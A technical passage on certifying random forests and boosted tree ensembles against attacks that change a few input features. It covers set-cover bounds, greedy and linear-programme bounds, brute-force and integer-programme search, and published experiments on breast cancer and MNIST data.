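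A tree can stay correct for several reasons when its path changes. In the larger example, Tree 2 stays correct because its new leaf has the same class as the old one. Two trees can also need different values of the same feature to become wrong. Suppose x_f is 4, one tree is wrong only for values above 5 and up to 8, and another is wrong only for values above 9. Both belong to S_f⁺, but no single value makes both wrong.

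A method that looks only at the paths of x cannot avoid this overestimate. For any forest and input x, we can relabel the correct trees so that every leaf off the path of x has the wrong class, and replace each wrong tree with a single wrong leaf. The sets and the deficit stay the same, but every cover is then a successful attack, because the attacker can move each chosen feature beyond all the thresholds in its direction. The chain trees in the hardness proof already have this form. Certifying more inputs therefore requires information about the parts of the trees off the path of x.

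It helps to know how many changes each tree can withstand. In their 2022 work on tampered training data, Hammoudeh and Lowd use this information for submodels. If it takes r changes to make a submodel fail, they require it to be covered r times instead of once, which turns the problem into partial set multicover. On six data sets, this gave the largest guarantees of their ensemble methods when each submodel was trained on the smallest share of the data they tested. But they counted only up to two changes per submodel, and for the second they considered only deletions of training records.

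Multicover can be unsound for decision trees if it uses the path sets, because a feature's path set leaves out trees that test the feature only after another change. Suppose a tree tests A, tests B only if A is raised, and is wrong only if both are raised. Making it wrong takes two changes, but the path of x tests only A, so only one set contains the tree. A rule that required two sets would never count this tree as wrong, even though an attacker with a budget of 2 can make it wrong. To keep the method sound, each feature's set would have to include every tree that tests the feature anywhere, which makes the sets larger.

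### A tree can belong to both direction sets

Both versions of the paper place a tree in S_f⁺ if its path contains a true test on f, and "otherwise" in S_f⁻. A programmer could easily implement this as an if-else statement that puts each tree in only one set. The certificates would then be unsound, because one path can test the same feature several times with different outcomes. If x_f is 4, a path may contain both x_f ≤ 5, which is true, and x_f ≤ 3, which is false. The attacker can then divert the input by raising or lowering x_f, so the tree belongs in both sets.

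Three trees are enough to produce a false certificate. Let x_f = 4, b = 1 and the correct class be +1:

- Tree P tests x_f ≤ 5 and, if that is true, x_f ≤ 3. It votes +1 for values above 3 and up to 5, and −1 for all others.
- Tree Q tests only x_f ≤ 3. It votes −1 if the test is true and +1 if it is false.
- Tree R tests a different feature g, and x passes the test.

All three trees are correct, so δ = 2.

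| Set | Correct construction | With the if-else statement |
|---|---|---|
| S_f⁺ | P | P |
| S_f⁻ | P, Q | Q |
| S_g⁺ | R | R |
| Most trees in one set | 2 | 1 |

The faulty program finds no set containing two trees and certifies the input. But if the attacker lowers x_f to 2, P and Q both vote −1 and the forest's prediction changes. The correct construction finds the cover S_f⁻, so it does not certify the input.

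The fix is to apply "otherwise" to each test instead of each tree. The program follows the path node by node and adds the tree to S_f⁺ at every true test on f and to S_f⁻ at every false one. The proof requires this reading because x and x′ may separate at any node on the path.

Such paths are common when each tree is trained on few features. For the wine data, Calzavara and colleagues trained forests in which 13 features were split without overlap among each group of eleven trees, so nine trees in each group had only one feature. Each tree could have up to eight leaves. A tree with eight leaves and one feature divides that feature's range into eight intervals, six of which have a threshold on both sides. An input in any of these six passes at least one test and fails at least one other, so the tree belongs in both sets.

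Allowing an attack to use both directions of a feature, or putting a tree in a set where it does not belong, only overestimates the attacker and loses some certificates. Leaving a tree out of a set where it belongs is more serious because it can produce false certificates.

### Largest cover, sufficient cover, smallest cover

The 2020 report states the problem as maximum coverage. It adds the number of trees that are already wrong to the size of the largest cover and compares the total with a majority. The 2021 paper subtracts the number of wrong trees from the majority to get δ, which turns the problem into partial set cover. Both forms certify the same inputs. For the nine trees and b = 2, the first form compares 4 + 0 with 5, and the second compares 4 with 5.

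The sentence stating this test in the 2020 report is missing a "not". As written, it rules out an attack when the covered and wrong trees together form a majority. The report's formulas for bounding the accuracy use the correct comparison.

The size of the largest cover shows how close the attacker comes to the deficit, whereas a search for a sufficient cover can stop at the first one it finds. Finding the fewest sets that cover δ trees shows for every budget whether x has a certificate. In the example this minimum is three, so x has a certificate for b = 1 and b = 2 but not for larger budgets.

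### More than two classes

With two classes, the deficit equals half the difference between the correct and the wrong votes, rounded up. Calzavara and colleagues use this form to sketch a version for more classes, which they did not test. Let C_y be the set of trees that vote for the correct class y, and C_c the set of those that vote for a rival class c. To make c catch up with y, the attacker must change at least

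δ_c = ⌈(|C_y| − |C_c|)/2⌉

trees, because one tree that switches from y to c reduces the lead by two votes and no other switch reduces it by more. The certifier builds the sets from all trees that do not already vote for c, and repeats the test for every rival. The input has a certificate only if no rival has a cover. For ten classes, this means nine covering problems per input.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) point out in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* that testing only the runner-up is not enough when several submodels in an ensemble share features. Suppose eight trees vote for apple (the correct class), five for pear and four for plum. One feature lies on the paths of all five pear trees and no others, and every other feature lies on the path of at most one tree. The deficit is 2 for both rivals. With a budget of 1, pear cannot win, since no feature affects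 more than one of the apple and plum trees. But if the attacker changes the shared feature and all five pear trees switch to plum, plum wins by nine votes to eight.

The sketch treats every switch as if it reduced the lead by two votes, which overstates the effect of trees that vote for a third class. If the shared feature lay on the paths of only three pear trees, the input would get no certificate, because three exceeds plum's deficit of 2. But plum would reach only seven votes against apple's eight. A more precise count, from a lemma by Hammoudeh and Lowd, gives a submodel weight 2 if it votes for the predicted class, 1 if it votes for a third class and 0 if it already votes for the rival. The certifier then compares the total weight of the chosen sets with the full lead. The three pear trees have a total weight of 3, less than apple's lead of 4, so the input now has a certificate for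 b = 1.

Ties need a rule here too. Hammoudeh and Lowd break them by label order, so a rival label wins a tie only if it comes before the predicted label. The formula for δ_c always lets the attacker win ties, which is sound under any rule.

### Medians and scores

The same sets can certify a forest that predicts a number if it outputs the median of its trees' predictions. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) reduce this case to voting. To prove that the output cannot rise above a limit, the certifier counts trees that predict at or below the limit as correct and the others as wrong. With an odd number of trees, the median exceeds the limit exactly when a majority of the predictions do. Adding a second certificate for a lower limit proves that the output stays within a range.

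When the trees' scores are added, the proof above carries over if each tree's weight is its score on x minus the lowest score in any of its leaves. With a threshold of zero, if the prediction is +1 and the total score is s, the attacker needs sets whose combined weight is at least s. The sets must now also include trees with negative scores, since those scores can fall further.

In the first section's example, three trees gave scores of 0.8, −0.3 and −0.1, a total of 0.4. If their lowest leaves hold −0.5, −0.4 and −0.2, their weights are 1.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Changes that affect only the second and third trees can lower the total by at most 0.2, so they cannot flip the prediction, but a change that affects the first tree might.

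## Bounding the attacker without solving the cover problem

Let M be the largest number of correct trees that an attacker can cover with b direction sets, using no feature in both directions. An input has a certificate if M < δ. Computing M is a maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard in general, but certification doesn't require the exact value. An upper bound U < δ is enough, because M ≤ U. A lower bound on M can't certify an input, however close it is to M.

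In their 2021 paper, Calzavara and colleagues tested two upper bounds, the fast bound and the exhaustive bound. They did not test the other bounds below, which follow from general results on covering problems.

### The fast and exhaustive bounds

For the fast bound, the certifier keeps the larger of S_f⁺ and S_f⁻ for each feature and adds up the b largest sizes. The union of these sets can't contain more trees than the sum of their sizes, so this sum is at least M. With d features, the certifier sorts d numbers once, and a larger budget adds almost no computation.

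The exhaustive bound goes through the choices of b sets, skips those that use a feature in both directions, and stops at the first whose union contains at least δ trees. If it finds none, the input is certified. There are at most C(d, b)·2^b choices, where C(d, b) is the number of ways to pick b features out of d. With 30 features and b = 3 this is 32,480, and a program that stores each set as a row of bits can form that many unions very quickly. With the 784 pixels of a small image and b = 20, there are about 10³⁹ ways to pick the features, even before choosing directions, so the exhaustive search is infeasible, but the fast bound still needs only one sort.

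In the nine-tree example of the previous section, S_A⁺ is {1, 2, 3}, S_B⁺ is {2, 3}, six other features have one tree each, and δ is 5. For b = 1 the fast bound is 3, which certifies the input. For b = 2 it is 3 + 2 = 5, which leaves the input undecided because the sum counts trees 2 and 3 twice. The largest union of two sets has only four trees, so the exhaustive bound certifies the input.

Deleting a redundant set first would have made the fast bound good enough here. S_B⁺ lies inside S_A⁺, so an attacker never gains by choosing B instead of A. Deleting S_B⁺ leaves M unchanged and lowers the fast bound to 3 + 1 = 4. This is safe only because S_A⁻ is empty. Otherwise the attacker might want to lower A and raise B, and deleting S_B⁺ could produce a false certificate.

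The fast bound also leaves undecided every input that the exhaustive bound does, because if b sets together contain δ trees, their sizes add up to at least δ. The exhaustive bound leaves every attackable input undecided, because every attackable input has a cover. Calzavara and colleagues avoid claiming these inclusions because the bounds do not yield a successful attack, but neither inclusion requires the bounds to yield one.

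### Repairing a greedy cover

The greedy method repeatedly picks the set that adds the most uncovered trees until it has b sets. It is fast even for large budgets. If the chosen sets cover at least δ trees, a cover exists, so no bound based on such sets can certify the input, and the certifier can go straight to exact search. If they cover fewer than δ, that alone does not rule out a cover.

Suppose a forest has eleven trees, all correct, so δ = 6. Five are constant, and the other six become wrong whenever the attacker raises any feature on their paths. Feature X is on the paths of trees 1, 2 and 3, Y on those of 4, 5 and 6, and Z on those of 2, 3, 4 and 5. With b = 2, greedy takes Z first and then gains one more tree from X or Y, for a total of five. A program that treated this as proof of safety would wrongly certify the input, because raising X and Y turns all six trees wrong and changes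 the forest's prediction by six votes to five.

Greedy can't fall arbitrarily far short, however. Suppose it has covered c trees so far. The best b sets cover M trees, so at least M − c of those are still uncovered, and one of the b sets must add at least (M − c)/b of them. Each step therefore closes at least a fraction 1/b of the gap. After b steps, the greedy total G satisfies

G ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/b)^b)·M.

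The factor is 1 for b = 1, 3/4 for b = 2 and 19/27 for b = 3, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 as b grows. Dividing G by this factor, or more simply by 1 − 1/e, gives an upper bound on M. In the eleven-tree forest, the bound is 5 / (3/4) ≈ 6.67, which is not below 6, so it does not produce the false certificate.

The argument assumes that greedy can choose any of the best b sets at every step, which can fail if greedy may not use both directions of a feature. Suppose S_f⁺ has 11 trees, S_g⁺ has 10 of those same trees, and S_f⁻ has 10 different ones. For b = 2, greedy takes S_f⁺, can no longer use S_f⁻, and gains nothing from S_g⁺. Dividing 11 by 3/4 gives 14.67, but S_f⁻ and S_g⁺ cover 20 trees. Sellier (2023), in *Parameterized Matroid-Constrained Maximum Coverage*, notes that a more involved method called continuous greedy can still achieve a ratio of 1 − 1/e under constraints of this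 kind. More simply, the certifier can let greedy use both directions of a feature. This cannot lower the true maximum, so the quotient remains an upper bound on M.

One can also bound M by adding to the greedy total instead of dividing it. Let P be any collection of sets, covering c trees in total, and let each feature's gain be the number of further trees its better direction would cover. Then M is at most c plus the sum of the b largest gains, because every tree in the best cover is either already covered by P or counted in the gain of one of the b chosen sets. If P is empty, this is the fast bound.

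The greedy algorithm doesn't always find the best P. In the nine-tree example with b = 2, it chooses A and D, which gives 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, a worse bound than the fast one. Starting from B alone gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which certifies the input. *Data-dependent Evaluations for Budgeted Submodular Maximization* (2026) tightens similar bounds by combining several starting collections in one linear programme, and tests this on problems that include maximum coverage.

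Balkanski, Qian and Singer (2021), in *Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization*, start from the elements (here, trees) instead of the sets (features). For a forest, let s_t be the size of the largest set that contains tree t. If a chosen feature covers t, it covers at most s_t trees in total, so t accounts for at least 1/s_t of that feature. Covering δ trees therefore takes at least as many features as the sum of the δ smallest values of 1/s_t, and the input is certified if this sum exceeds b. In the nine-tree example, the five smallest values are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1, which add up to 3, so two features cannot cover five trees. This test also needs little more than a sort. If both tests ignore the rule about opposite directions, this one certifies every input that the fast bound certifies.

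### A linear programme between the two bounds

A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities, and solvers can do this in polynomial time. To get one from the cover problem, we let the attacker choose fractions of sets. Let y_S be the chosen fraction of set S, and z_t the extent to which tree t is covered:

maximise Σ_t z_t

subject to

- z_t ≤ the sum of y_S over all sets S that contain t, and 0 ≤ z_t ≤ 1, for every correct tree t,
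- Σ_S y_S ≤ b, with every y_S ≥ 0,
- y_S ≤ 1 in total over the two directions of each feature.

Chekuri and colleagues use this programme without the last constraint, which is specific to direction sets. Let L be its optimal value and F the fast bound. Then

M ≤ L ≤ F.

The first inequality holds because any choice of b whole sets is also a fractional choice, with every y_S equal to 0 or 1. For the second, replacing each z_t with the sum that bounds it shows that the total is at most Σ_S |S|·y_S. Since each y_S is at most 1 and together they sum to at most b, this is largest when y_S = 1 for the b largest sets and 0 for the rest.

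The three values can all differ. Take ten trees whose paths test the ten different pairs of five features, all in the same direction, and let b = 3. Each feature is on four paths, so F = 12. Setting every y_S to 3/5 gives each tree 6/5, enough to cover it fully, so L = 10. But an attacker who picks any three features misses the tree that tests the other two, so M = 9. With δ = 10, only the exhaustive bound certifies this input.

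L is also at least as tight as the other polynomial-time bounds above. For the bound that starts from a collection P, the trees in P contribute at most c to L, and the others at most the b largest gains. For the test with 1/s_t, the same replacement shows that the sum of z_t/s_t is at most b. For the greedy quotient, Chekuri and colleagues prove that greedy covers at least 1 − 1/e of the fractional optimum, not just of M. In the nine-tree example with b = 2, the methods compare as follows:

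| Method | Value | Certifies, with δ = 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy cover | 4 | No, since it is only a lower bound |
| Greedy cover divided by 3/4 | 5.33 | No |
| Greedy cover plus the two largest gains | 6 | No |
| Fast bound | 5 | No |
| Sum of the values 1/s_t | at most 4 trees | Yes |
| Linear programme | 4 | Yes |
| Exhaustive bound | 4 | Yes |

Solvers work with rounded numbers, so if L comes out just below δ, the certifier should check the result in exact arithmetic.

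Requiring every y_S and z_t to be 0 or 1 turns the linear programme into an integer programme whose value is M. Hammoudeh and Lowd use such an integer programme for ensembles with overlapping training data. Their solver has a time limit, and if it reaches it, it usually still returns a guaranteed bound, which they say is much better than the greedy one.

### What approximation theory can promise

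Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time bound can always be much tighter than the greedy quotient. *Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage* (2019) restates the reduction that shows this. For any fixed ε > 0, it produces covering problems in which either some b sets cover everything or every choice of b sets covers less than a fraction 1 − 1/e + ε. An upper bound that never exceeded M by more than 50%, say, would distinguish the two cases. A fast method must therefore overshoot M by about 58% in the worst case. A small budget doesn't remove the limit. *Fixed Budget vs. Covering Target* (Kundu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, under a standard hypothesis about the difficulty of 3-SAT, beating 1 − 1/e takes time whose exponent grows in proportion to b.

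Greedy does much better on ordinary data. Balkanski and colleagues applied a more general version of their bound to a range of large real data sets and found that greedy almost always reached over 85% of the optimum, and often over 95%. The data sets were not forests, but the result suggests that upper bounds that take little compute can be close to M in practice. Average-case theory is less helpful at this scale. A lemma in *On the Average-Case Performance of Greedy for Maximum Coverage* (2026) shows that greedy's expected result on random problems approaches the optimum as the number of elements grows. With 300 trees, 60 sets and b = 3, however, the lemma's error term is so large that its guarantee is weaker than 1 − 1/e.

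Short paths improve the guarantees. A path with at most μ tests puts its tree in at most μ direction sets, and Sellier reports that a polynomial-time algorithm can then cover at least 1 − (1 − 1/μ)^μ of the maximum. This fraction is 100% for stumps, 75% for two tests and about 70% for three. The algorithm rounds a fractional solution to an integer one, so M is at least the same fraction of L. With three tests per path, L is at most about 1.42 times M.

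Short paths also allow a search of only the largest sets. *Approximating the MaxCover Problem with Bounded Frequencies in FPT Time* (2013) uses this idea to reach any desired ratio. In Sellier's version, which allows for the rule about opposite directions, some choice from the ρ·b largest sets covers at least 1 − (μ − 1)/ρ of the maximum. For images with 784 pixels, b = 3 and at most three tests per path, a full search would check 640 million choices. Setting ρ = 20 leaves 60 sets and at most 34,220 choices, and dividing the best result by 0.9 gives an upper bound on M. For a data set with 30 features, the search is no smaller, because there are only 60 direction sets in total.

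Approximation algorithms can also bound the number of features needed to cover δ trees. If an algorithm finds a cover with q features, guaranteed to be at most r times the minimum, then every cover needs at least q/r features. For ordinary set cover, rounding a linear programme gives r = μ. *On the Partition Set Cover Problem* (2018) reports that partial set cover has matching guarantees in many cases, including r = 2 for partial vertex cover, where every tree lies in exactly two sets. For the greedy algorithm, r grows with the logarithm of the largest set's size. Hammoudeh and Lowd considered dividing the size of the greedy cover by this factor, but doing so usually cancelled everything they had gained from overlapping training data.

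The loss is just as serious for forests. In the idealised forest of the previous section, each direction set has 15 trees, δ is 150, and the fast bound proves that a cover needs at least ten features. If the greedy algorithm picks 13, dividing by its approximation factor of about 3.3 proves only that a cover needs at least four.

Much sharper guarantees are possible with a longer running time. Kundu and colleagues give a randomised algorithm that, whenever b sets reach the target δ, finds b + 1 sets that reach it with probability at least 1 − 1/e. It requires a structural condition on the sets, which forests with short paths meet because no tree lies in many sets. If repeated runs fail, almost certainly no b sets reach δ. The method can leave an input undecided only if b + 1 sets are enough. But its running time contains a factor 2^O(Γ·b·log b), where Γ measures how intricately the sets overlap,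 and for b = 3 and 30 features it seems unlikely to be faster than trying 32,480 choices. The certificates would also have a small chance of being wrong, unlike those from the exhaustive bound.

The problem also becomes tractable when δ is small. *Parameterized Algorithms for Partial Cover Problems* (2008) notes that partial cover is FPT if both the number of sets and the number of elements to cover are parameters. The algorithm in *Representative Families* (2014) processes the sets one at a time. For each number of sets used and elements covered, it keeps a small family of partial solutions that can replace all the others. This is of limited use for certification, since a small δ means the vote was already close. If a single feature lies on δ of the correct paths in the same direction, the input has a cover even for b = 1.

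### How tight the bounds are on trained forests

The breast cancer figures in the first section, for a budget of 3, come from a larger comparison in the 2021 paper. Its forests have about 300 trees with eight leaves each and were trained to withstand b changed features, while the attacker may change k. The table below converts the published accuracies to counts out of the 114 test records. Each cell lists, in order, the number of records that are correctly classified and truly safe, the number that the exhaustive bound certifies, and the number that the fast bound certifies.

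| Trained for | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 104 / 101 / 101 | 87 / 0 / 0 | 21 / 0 / 0 |
| b = 2 | 104 / 103 / 103 | 96 / 95 / 94 | 74 / 0 / 0 |
| b = 3 | 104 / 104 / 104 | 98 / 97 / 96 | 89 / 87 / 84 |
| b = 4 | 103 / 103 / 103 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 91 / 91 / 91 |
| b = 5 | 102 / 102 / 102 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 93 / 93 / 92 |

When k is at most b, both bounds are very good. Of the 1,182 safe records in total across these twelve settings, the exhaustive bound misses 8 and the fast bound misses 14. For k = 1 the two bounds are equal by definition, because there is only one set and so nothing is counted twice. The linear programme's bound lies between them, so on these forests it could certify at most three more records than the fast bound in any one setting.

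When k exceeds b, both bounds certify no records, even though 87 of the 114 are safe in one case and 74 in another. They miss these records because they assume that changing any feature on a tree's path makes the tree wrong. A better bound on M would not help, because the exhaustive bound already solves the cover problem exactly.

The change is so abrupt because of how these forests are built. They consist of r groups of 2b + 1 trees, and each feature is available to only one tree per group, so k features can affect at most k·r trees. If all trees are correct, the attacker must affect at least (b + ½)·r of them, which is impossible for k = b but may be possible for k = b + 1. Calzavara and colleagues conclude that a large enough cover always exists when k > b. The counting argument shows only that one may exist, since a feature's sets contain a tree only if the input's path through it tests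 that feature. A forest with many rarely tested features could still have certificates beyond its training budget.

The bounds were somewhat looser in two other experiments. The 2021 paper also tested forests in which each group of trees takes a majority vote and the groups then vote. With b = k = 3, the exhaustive bound certified 84 of the 90 safe records and the fast bound certified 80. In their 2020 report, Calzavara and colleagues used about 100 trees with a single vote. For b = k = 2, accuracy under attack was 0.870, and the bounds gave 0.835 and 0.820. The corresponding gaps with 300 trees were about a third as large, but the two experiments also split the data differently, so the number of trees may not explain the difference.

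The 2021 paper tests larger budgets on MNIST images of handwritten digits, with forests that distinguish 0 from 1, 5 from 6, or 1 from 7. Each image has 784 pixels, too many for exact search, so the paper reports only the fast bound. This bound still guarantees reasonable accuracy when the attacker may change more than 20 pixels. The guarantee is weakest for 5 and 6, and the authors infer that an attacker needs to change fewer pixels there. They may be right, but the fast bound could also be looser on this pair, and one can't tell which without exact figures. Adding up 20 sets leaves much more room for double counting than adding up three, so the linear programme might improve on the fast bound here, where the exhaustive bound is too slow to try.

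## Settling the undecided inputs by exact search

When some choice of b features covers δ correct trees, the previous section's bounds cannot show whether an attack exists. The certifier must then run changed inputs through the trees and check which leaves they reach. Although the attacker can choose from infinitely many values, this takes finitely many steps because a tree only compares each value with its thresholds.

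### Which values need checking

If a forest tests feature f against K_f different thresholds, the thresholds divide the range of f into K_f + 1 intervals. Two values in the same interval pass and fail the same tests, so they lead to the same leaf in every tree, and the certifier needs to try only one value from each interval. Calzavara and colleagues use the thresholds and infinity. Since the tests have the form x_f ≤ v, each threshold is the largest value in its interval, and infinity represents the interval above the last threshold.

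An attacker can move f into K_f other intervals. With a budget of b, the number of changed inputs to check is therefore

N = Σ_F Π_{f in F} K_f,

where the sum runs over all sets F of between 1 and b features. Take three features with 3, 5 and 2 thresholds and a budget of 2. Changing one feature gives 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 inputs, and changing two gives 15 + 6 + 10 = 31, so there are 41 to check. The brute-force search of Calzavara and colleagues does slightly more work but is simpler to program. It picks exactly b features and tries every interval for each, including the current one, which gives 4·6 + 4·3 + 6·3 = 54 inputs with some repeats. Attacks on fewer than b features are among them, because a feature can stay in its own interval.

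For the earlier forest of 300 trees and 30 features, raising the budget from 2 to 3 increases the number of changed inputs from about 2.1 million to about 1.39 billion. Running them all through the forest takes about 418 billion tree evaluations. Some of this work is unnecessary, since a tree that tests none of the changed features keeps its vote. In a forest trained by feature partitioning for b = 3, three changes affect at most three trees in every seven, so the program can reuse the other votes.

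### Cheap tests first

Brute force is too slow for a whole test set, but most inputs don't need it. Calzavara and colleagues propose a cascade in which every correctly classified input first goes through the fast bound. Inputs that remain undecided go to the exhaustive bound, and those still undecided go to brute force. Neither bound certifies an attackable input, and brute force settles every input it receives, so the cascade gives the exact accuracy under attack.

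They timed the cascade on the breast cancer data with about 300 trees of eight leaves each. The table gives average times per input, with the share of inputs that reach each stage in brackets:

| | One feature | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force alone | 263.6 ms | 1,053.4 ms | 3,635 s |
| Whole cascade | 27.1 ms | 166.0 ms | 36 s |
| Fast bound | 2.7 ms (100%) | 3.2 ms (100%) | 3.3 ms (100%) |
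| Exhaustive bound | 0.8 ms (2%) | 2.0 ms (8%) | 29.7 ms (20%) |
| Brute force in the cascade | 23.6 ms (2%) | 160.8 ms (7%) | 36 s (18%) |

For three features, the cascade is about 100 times faster than brute force alone, taking 68 minutes instead of nearly five days on a test set of 114 records. It is about ten times faster for one feature and six times faster for two.

Brute force still accounts for 87% of the cascade's time for one feature, 97% for two and 99.9% for three, so speeding up this last stage would save far more time than speeding up the bounds. Brute force alone takes only four times as long for two features as for one, although a forest of this size has roughly a thousand times as many candidates for two. Most of the time for one feature is therefore probably fixed program overhead, so there seems to be room for improvement even with small budgets.

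Many of the inputs that reach the final brute-force stage can be attacked, so no sound bound could have certified them. For the forest trained to withstand three changes, 18 of the 20 inputs that reach this stage can be attacked. The shares this forest leaves undecided match those in the last column of the table.

The last stage can also skip most combinations of features. Every attack gives a cover, and the proof shows that this cover consists of the attacked features and the directions in which they change. The certifier can therefore list all the covers and, for each one, try new values only for its features and only in its directions. The published cascade instead stops at the first cover and then tries every combination of features.

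The nine-tree example has eight features with one threshold each, so an attacker with a budget of 3 can choose from 8 + 28 + 56 = 92 changed inputs. Only 15 of these correspond to covers, the ones that raise A and two of the features D to I. In each of them, as before, tree 2 stays correct and only four trees turn wrong, so checking these 15 inputs instead of all 92 is enough to certify the prediction for b = 3. With a budget of 4, raising A and three of the features D to I flips the prediction.

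### The search as an integer programme

Brute force checks candidates one at a time, but a solver can often rule out many at once if the problem is written as a mixed-integer programme, a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver fixes a few variables and computes a bound on what the remaining ones could achieve. If the bound is no better than the best solution found so far, it drops all candidates with those fixed values. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote such a programme for finding the smallest attack on an ensemble with additive scoring.

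They illustrate it with a single tree, two features and the input x₀ = 0, x₁ = 3. The root tests x₀ < 2. If true, a second node tests x₀ < 1, leading to leaf 1 (score −2) if true and leaf 2 (score 1) if false. If the root's test is false, another node tests x₁ < 1, leading to leaf 3 (score −1) if true and leaf 4 (score 2) if false. The input reaches leaf 1, so the prediction is −1.

The programme has two kinds of variables. The predicate variables p₀, p₁ and p₂ are 1 if the tests x₀ < 2, x₀ < 1 and x₁ < 1 are true for the changed input, and 0 otherwise. The leaf variables l₁ to l₄ lie between 0 and 1 and mark the leaf that the changed input reaches. The full programme is:

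minimise 1 − p₁ + p₂

subject to

- p₁ ≤ p₀ (predicate consistency),
- l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1 (one leaf per tree),
- l₁ + l₂ = p₀ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄) (the root),
- l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ and l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄ (the other two nodes),
- −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0 (misclassification).

The first constraint holds because any number below 1 is also below 2. An equation links the root's test to the leaves because every input passes through the root. The other nodes have inequalities because the input may never reach them. These constraints force every leaf variable to be 0 or 1, so the solver only has to branch on the predicates. The misclassification constraint also accepts a score of exactly zero, which the classifier would still label −1. This slightly favours the attacker, so it cannot produce a false certificate.

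The objective counts changed features. At the start p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, so the objective is 0. x₀ leaves its interval exactly when p₁ becomes 0, and x₁ leaves its interval exactly when p₂ becomes 1. In general, each feature adds at most two terms to the objective. If a feature's value starts between two neighbouring thresholds, with variables p_j = 0 and p_{j+1} = 1, it adds p_j + (1 − p_{j+1}), which is 0 inside that interval and 1 anywhere else, however far the value moves.

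We can solve the example by hand. Changing no features requires p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, which forces p₀ = 1 and l₁ = 1. The score is then −2, which violates the misclassification constraint. Setting p₁ = 0 and leaving p₀ = 1 changes one feature and leads to leaf 2, whose score of 1 satisfies the constraint. The smallest attack therefore changes one feature, for example by setting x₀ to 1.5.

For a forest, the misclassification constraint sums over the leaves of all trees, and identical tests in different trees share a predicate variable. A forest of 300 trees with eight leaves each needs at most 2,100 predicate variables and 2,400 leaf variables. The programme can also include rules about valid records. For example, if K binary columns represent one category, a single equation ensures that exactly one of them is 1. Switching categories then changes two columns, but giving each of these columns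 a weight of ½ in the objective makes the switch count as one change.

If the smallest attack must change more than b features, the input is certified for b. The certifier doesn't need to find the exact minimum. It can limit attacks to at most b changed features and check whether any exist, which may be much easier than finding the smallest one, as *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) points out. A solver that minimises the number of changed features can also stop as soon as its lower bound exceeds b or it finds an attack that changes at most b features.

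### Handwritten twos and sixes

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the programme on MNIST images of the digits 2 and 6. They trained a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 and a random forest of 80 trees with depths of up to 22, along with five models of other kinds. The two tree ensembles misclassified 0.25% and 0.20% of the test images. They then took 100 images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest attack on each under four distance measures, including L0. The solver found optimal attacks on both tree ensembles, which were the least robust of the seven models under every measure.

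The solver did much worse on a hardened ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 6, trained on images with up to 28 maliciously changed pixels. The search was still running after a day on a six-core machine, so the researchers gave the solver an attack from a faster method as a starting point, stopped it after an hour and reported the best attack it had found.

That attack gives only an upper bound on the number of pixels an attacker needs. The paper concludes that the hardened model is more robust to L0 attacks than the previous best model, a support vector machine, but the search for attacks on that model was also inexact, so the comparison is evidence of greater robustness rather than a certificate. Exact search may have been difficult partly because the hardened model is robust, since the solver has to rule out all smaller attacks before it can prove that an attack is the smallest. The trees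 were also deeper, with up to 64 leaves instead of 16.

### Looking for attacks first

A successful attack proves that an input is not robust, and a fast attack search often finds one long before an exact solver finishes. If the search is run first on the inputs that the bounds leave undecided, the solver only has to handle those for which the search found no attack.

Kantchelian and colleagues describe a fast search for sparse attacks. It repeatedly makes the single-feature change that moves the score furthest towards the wrong class, until the prediction flips. To find the best change, the program follows every branch of each tree that x could reach with at most one feature changed. At each leaf it records which feature has to change, the interval of suitable values and the effect on the score, then it combines these records across all trees. This takes on the order of s·log s steps for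 a model of size s. If the program instead tried every threshold and ran the whole forest each time, the number of steps would also grow with the number of trees.

The first step finds the best single change exactly. If that change does not flip the prediction, the input has a certificate for b = 1 without an integer programme. For larger budgets, the search can miss attacks. In the eleven-tree forest of the previous section, it would start with feature Z and need three changes, although changing X and Y is enough.

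One can speed up the search further by learning from earlier attacks. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, generated 10,000 attacks on each of two data sets and found that fewer than 10% of the features appeared in more than 5% of the attacks. Their method first searches only among the features that attacks use most often, on average 17% of the total. It holds the others fixed and shrinks the trees by removing the branches that this makes unreachable. An attack on the smaller trees also works on the full forest. A failed search is inconclusive because an attack may need one of the fixed features, so the method then searches the full forest.

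The restricted search found about 90% of the existing attacks, and the two-step method was on average four times as fast as the full search alone. These experiments cover only L∞ attacks, which make small changes to all features, so the gains may differ for sparse attacks. But the pruning argument holds for both, and restricting the features could help even more when the attacker may change only a few. For example, restricting the search to 17% of 784 pixels reduces the number of ways to choose three from about 80 million to about 383,000. The restricted search wastes time on safe inputs, which is a reason to run it after the bounds.

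### Solvers from 2025 and 2026

Several recent exact solvers come from research on explanations. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would have led to a different decision, such as granting a loan instead of refusing it. If size is the number of features changed, a counterfactual explanation is also the smallest sparse attack.

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to find such changes on ten data sets. The paper's own method uses constraint programming, in which each variable has a finite list of possible values and the solver keeps deleting values that would violate a constraint. Each numerical feature needs only one variable, the index of its interval, instead of a yes-or-no variable for every threshold. The objective raises the distance each feature moves to a power p ≥ 0, so setting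 p = 0 counts the changed features.

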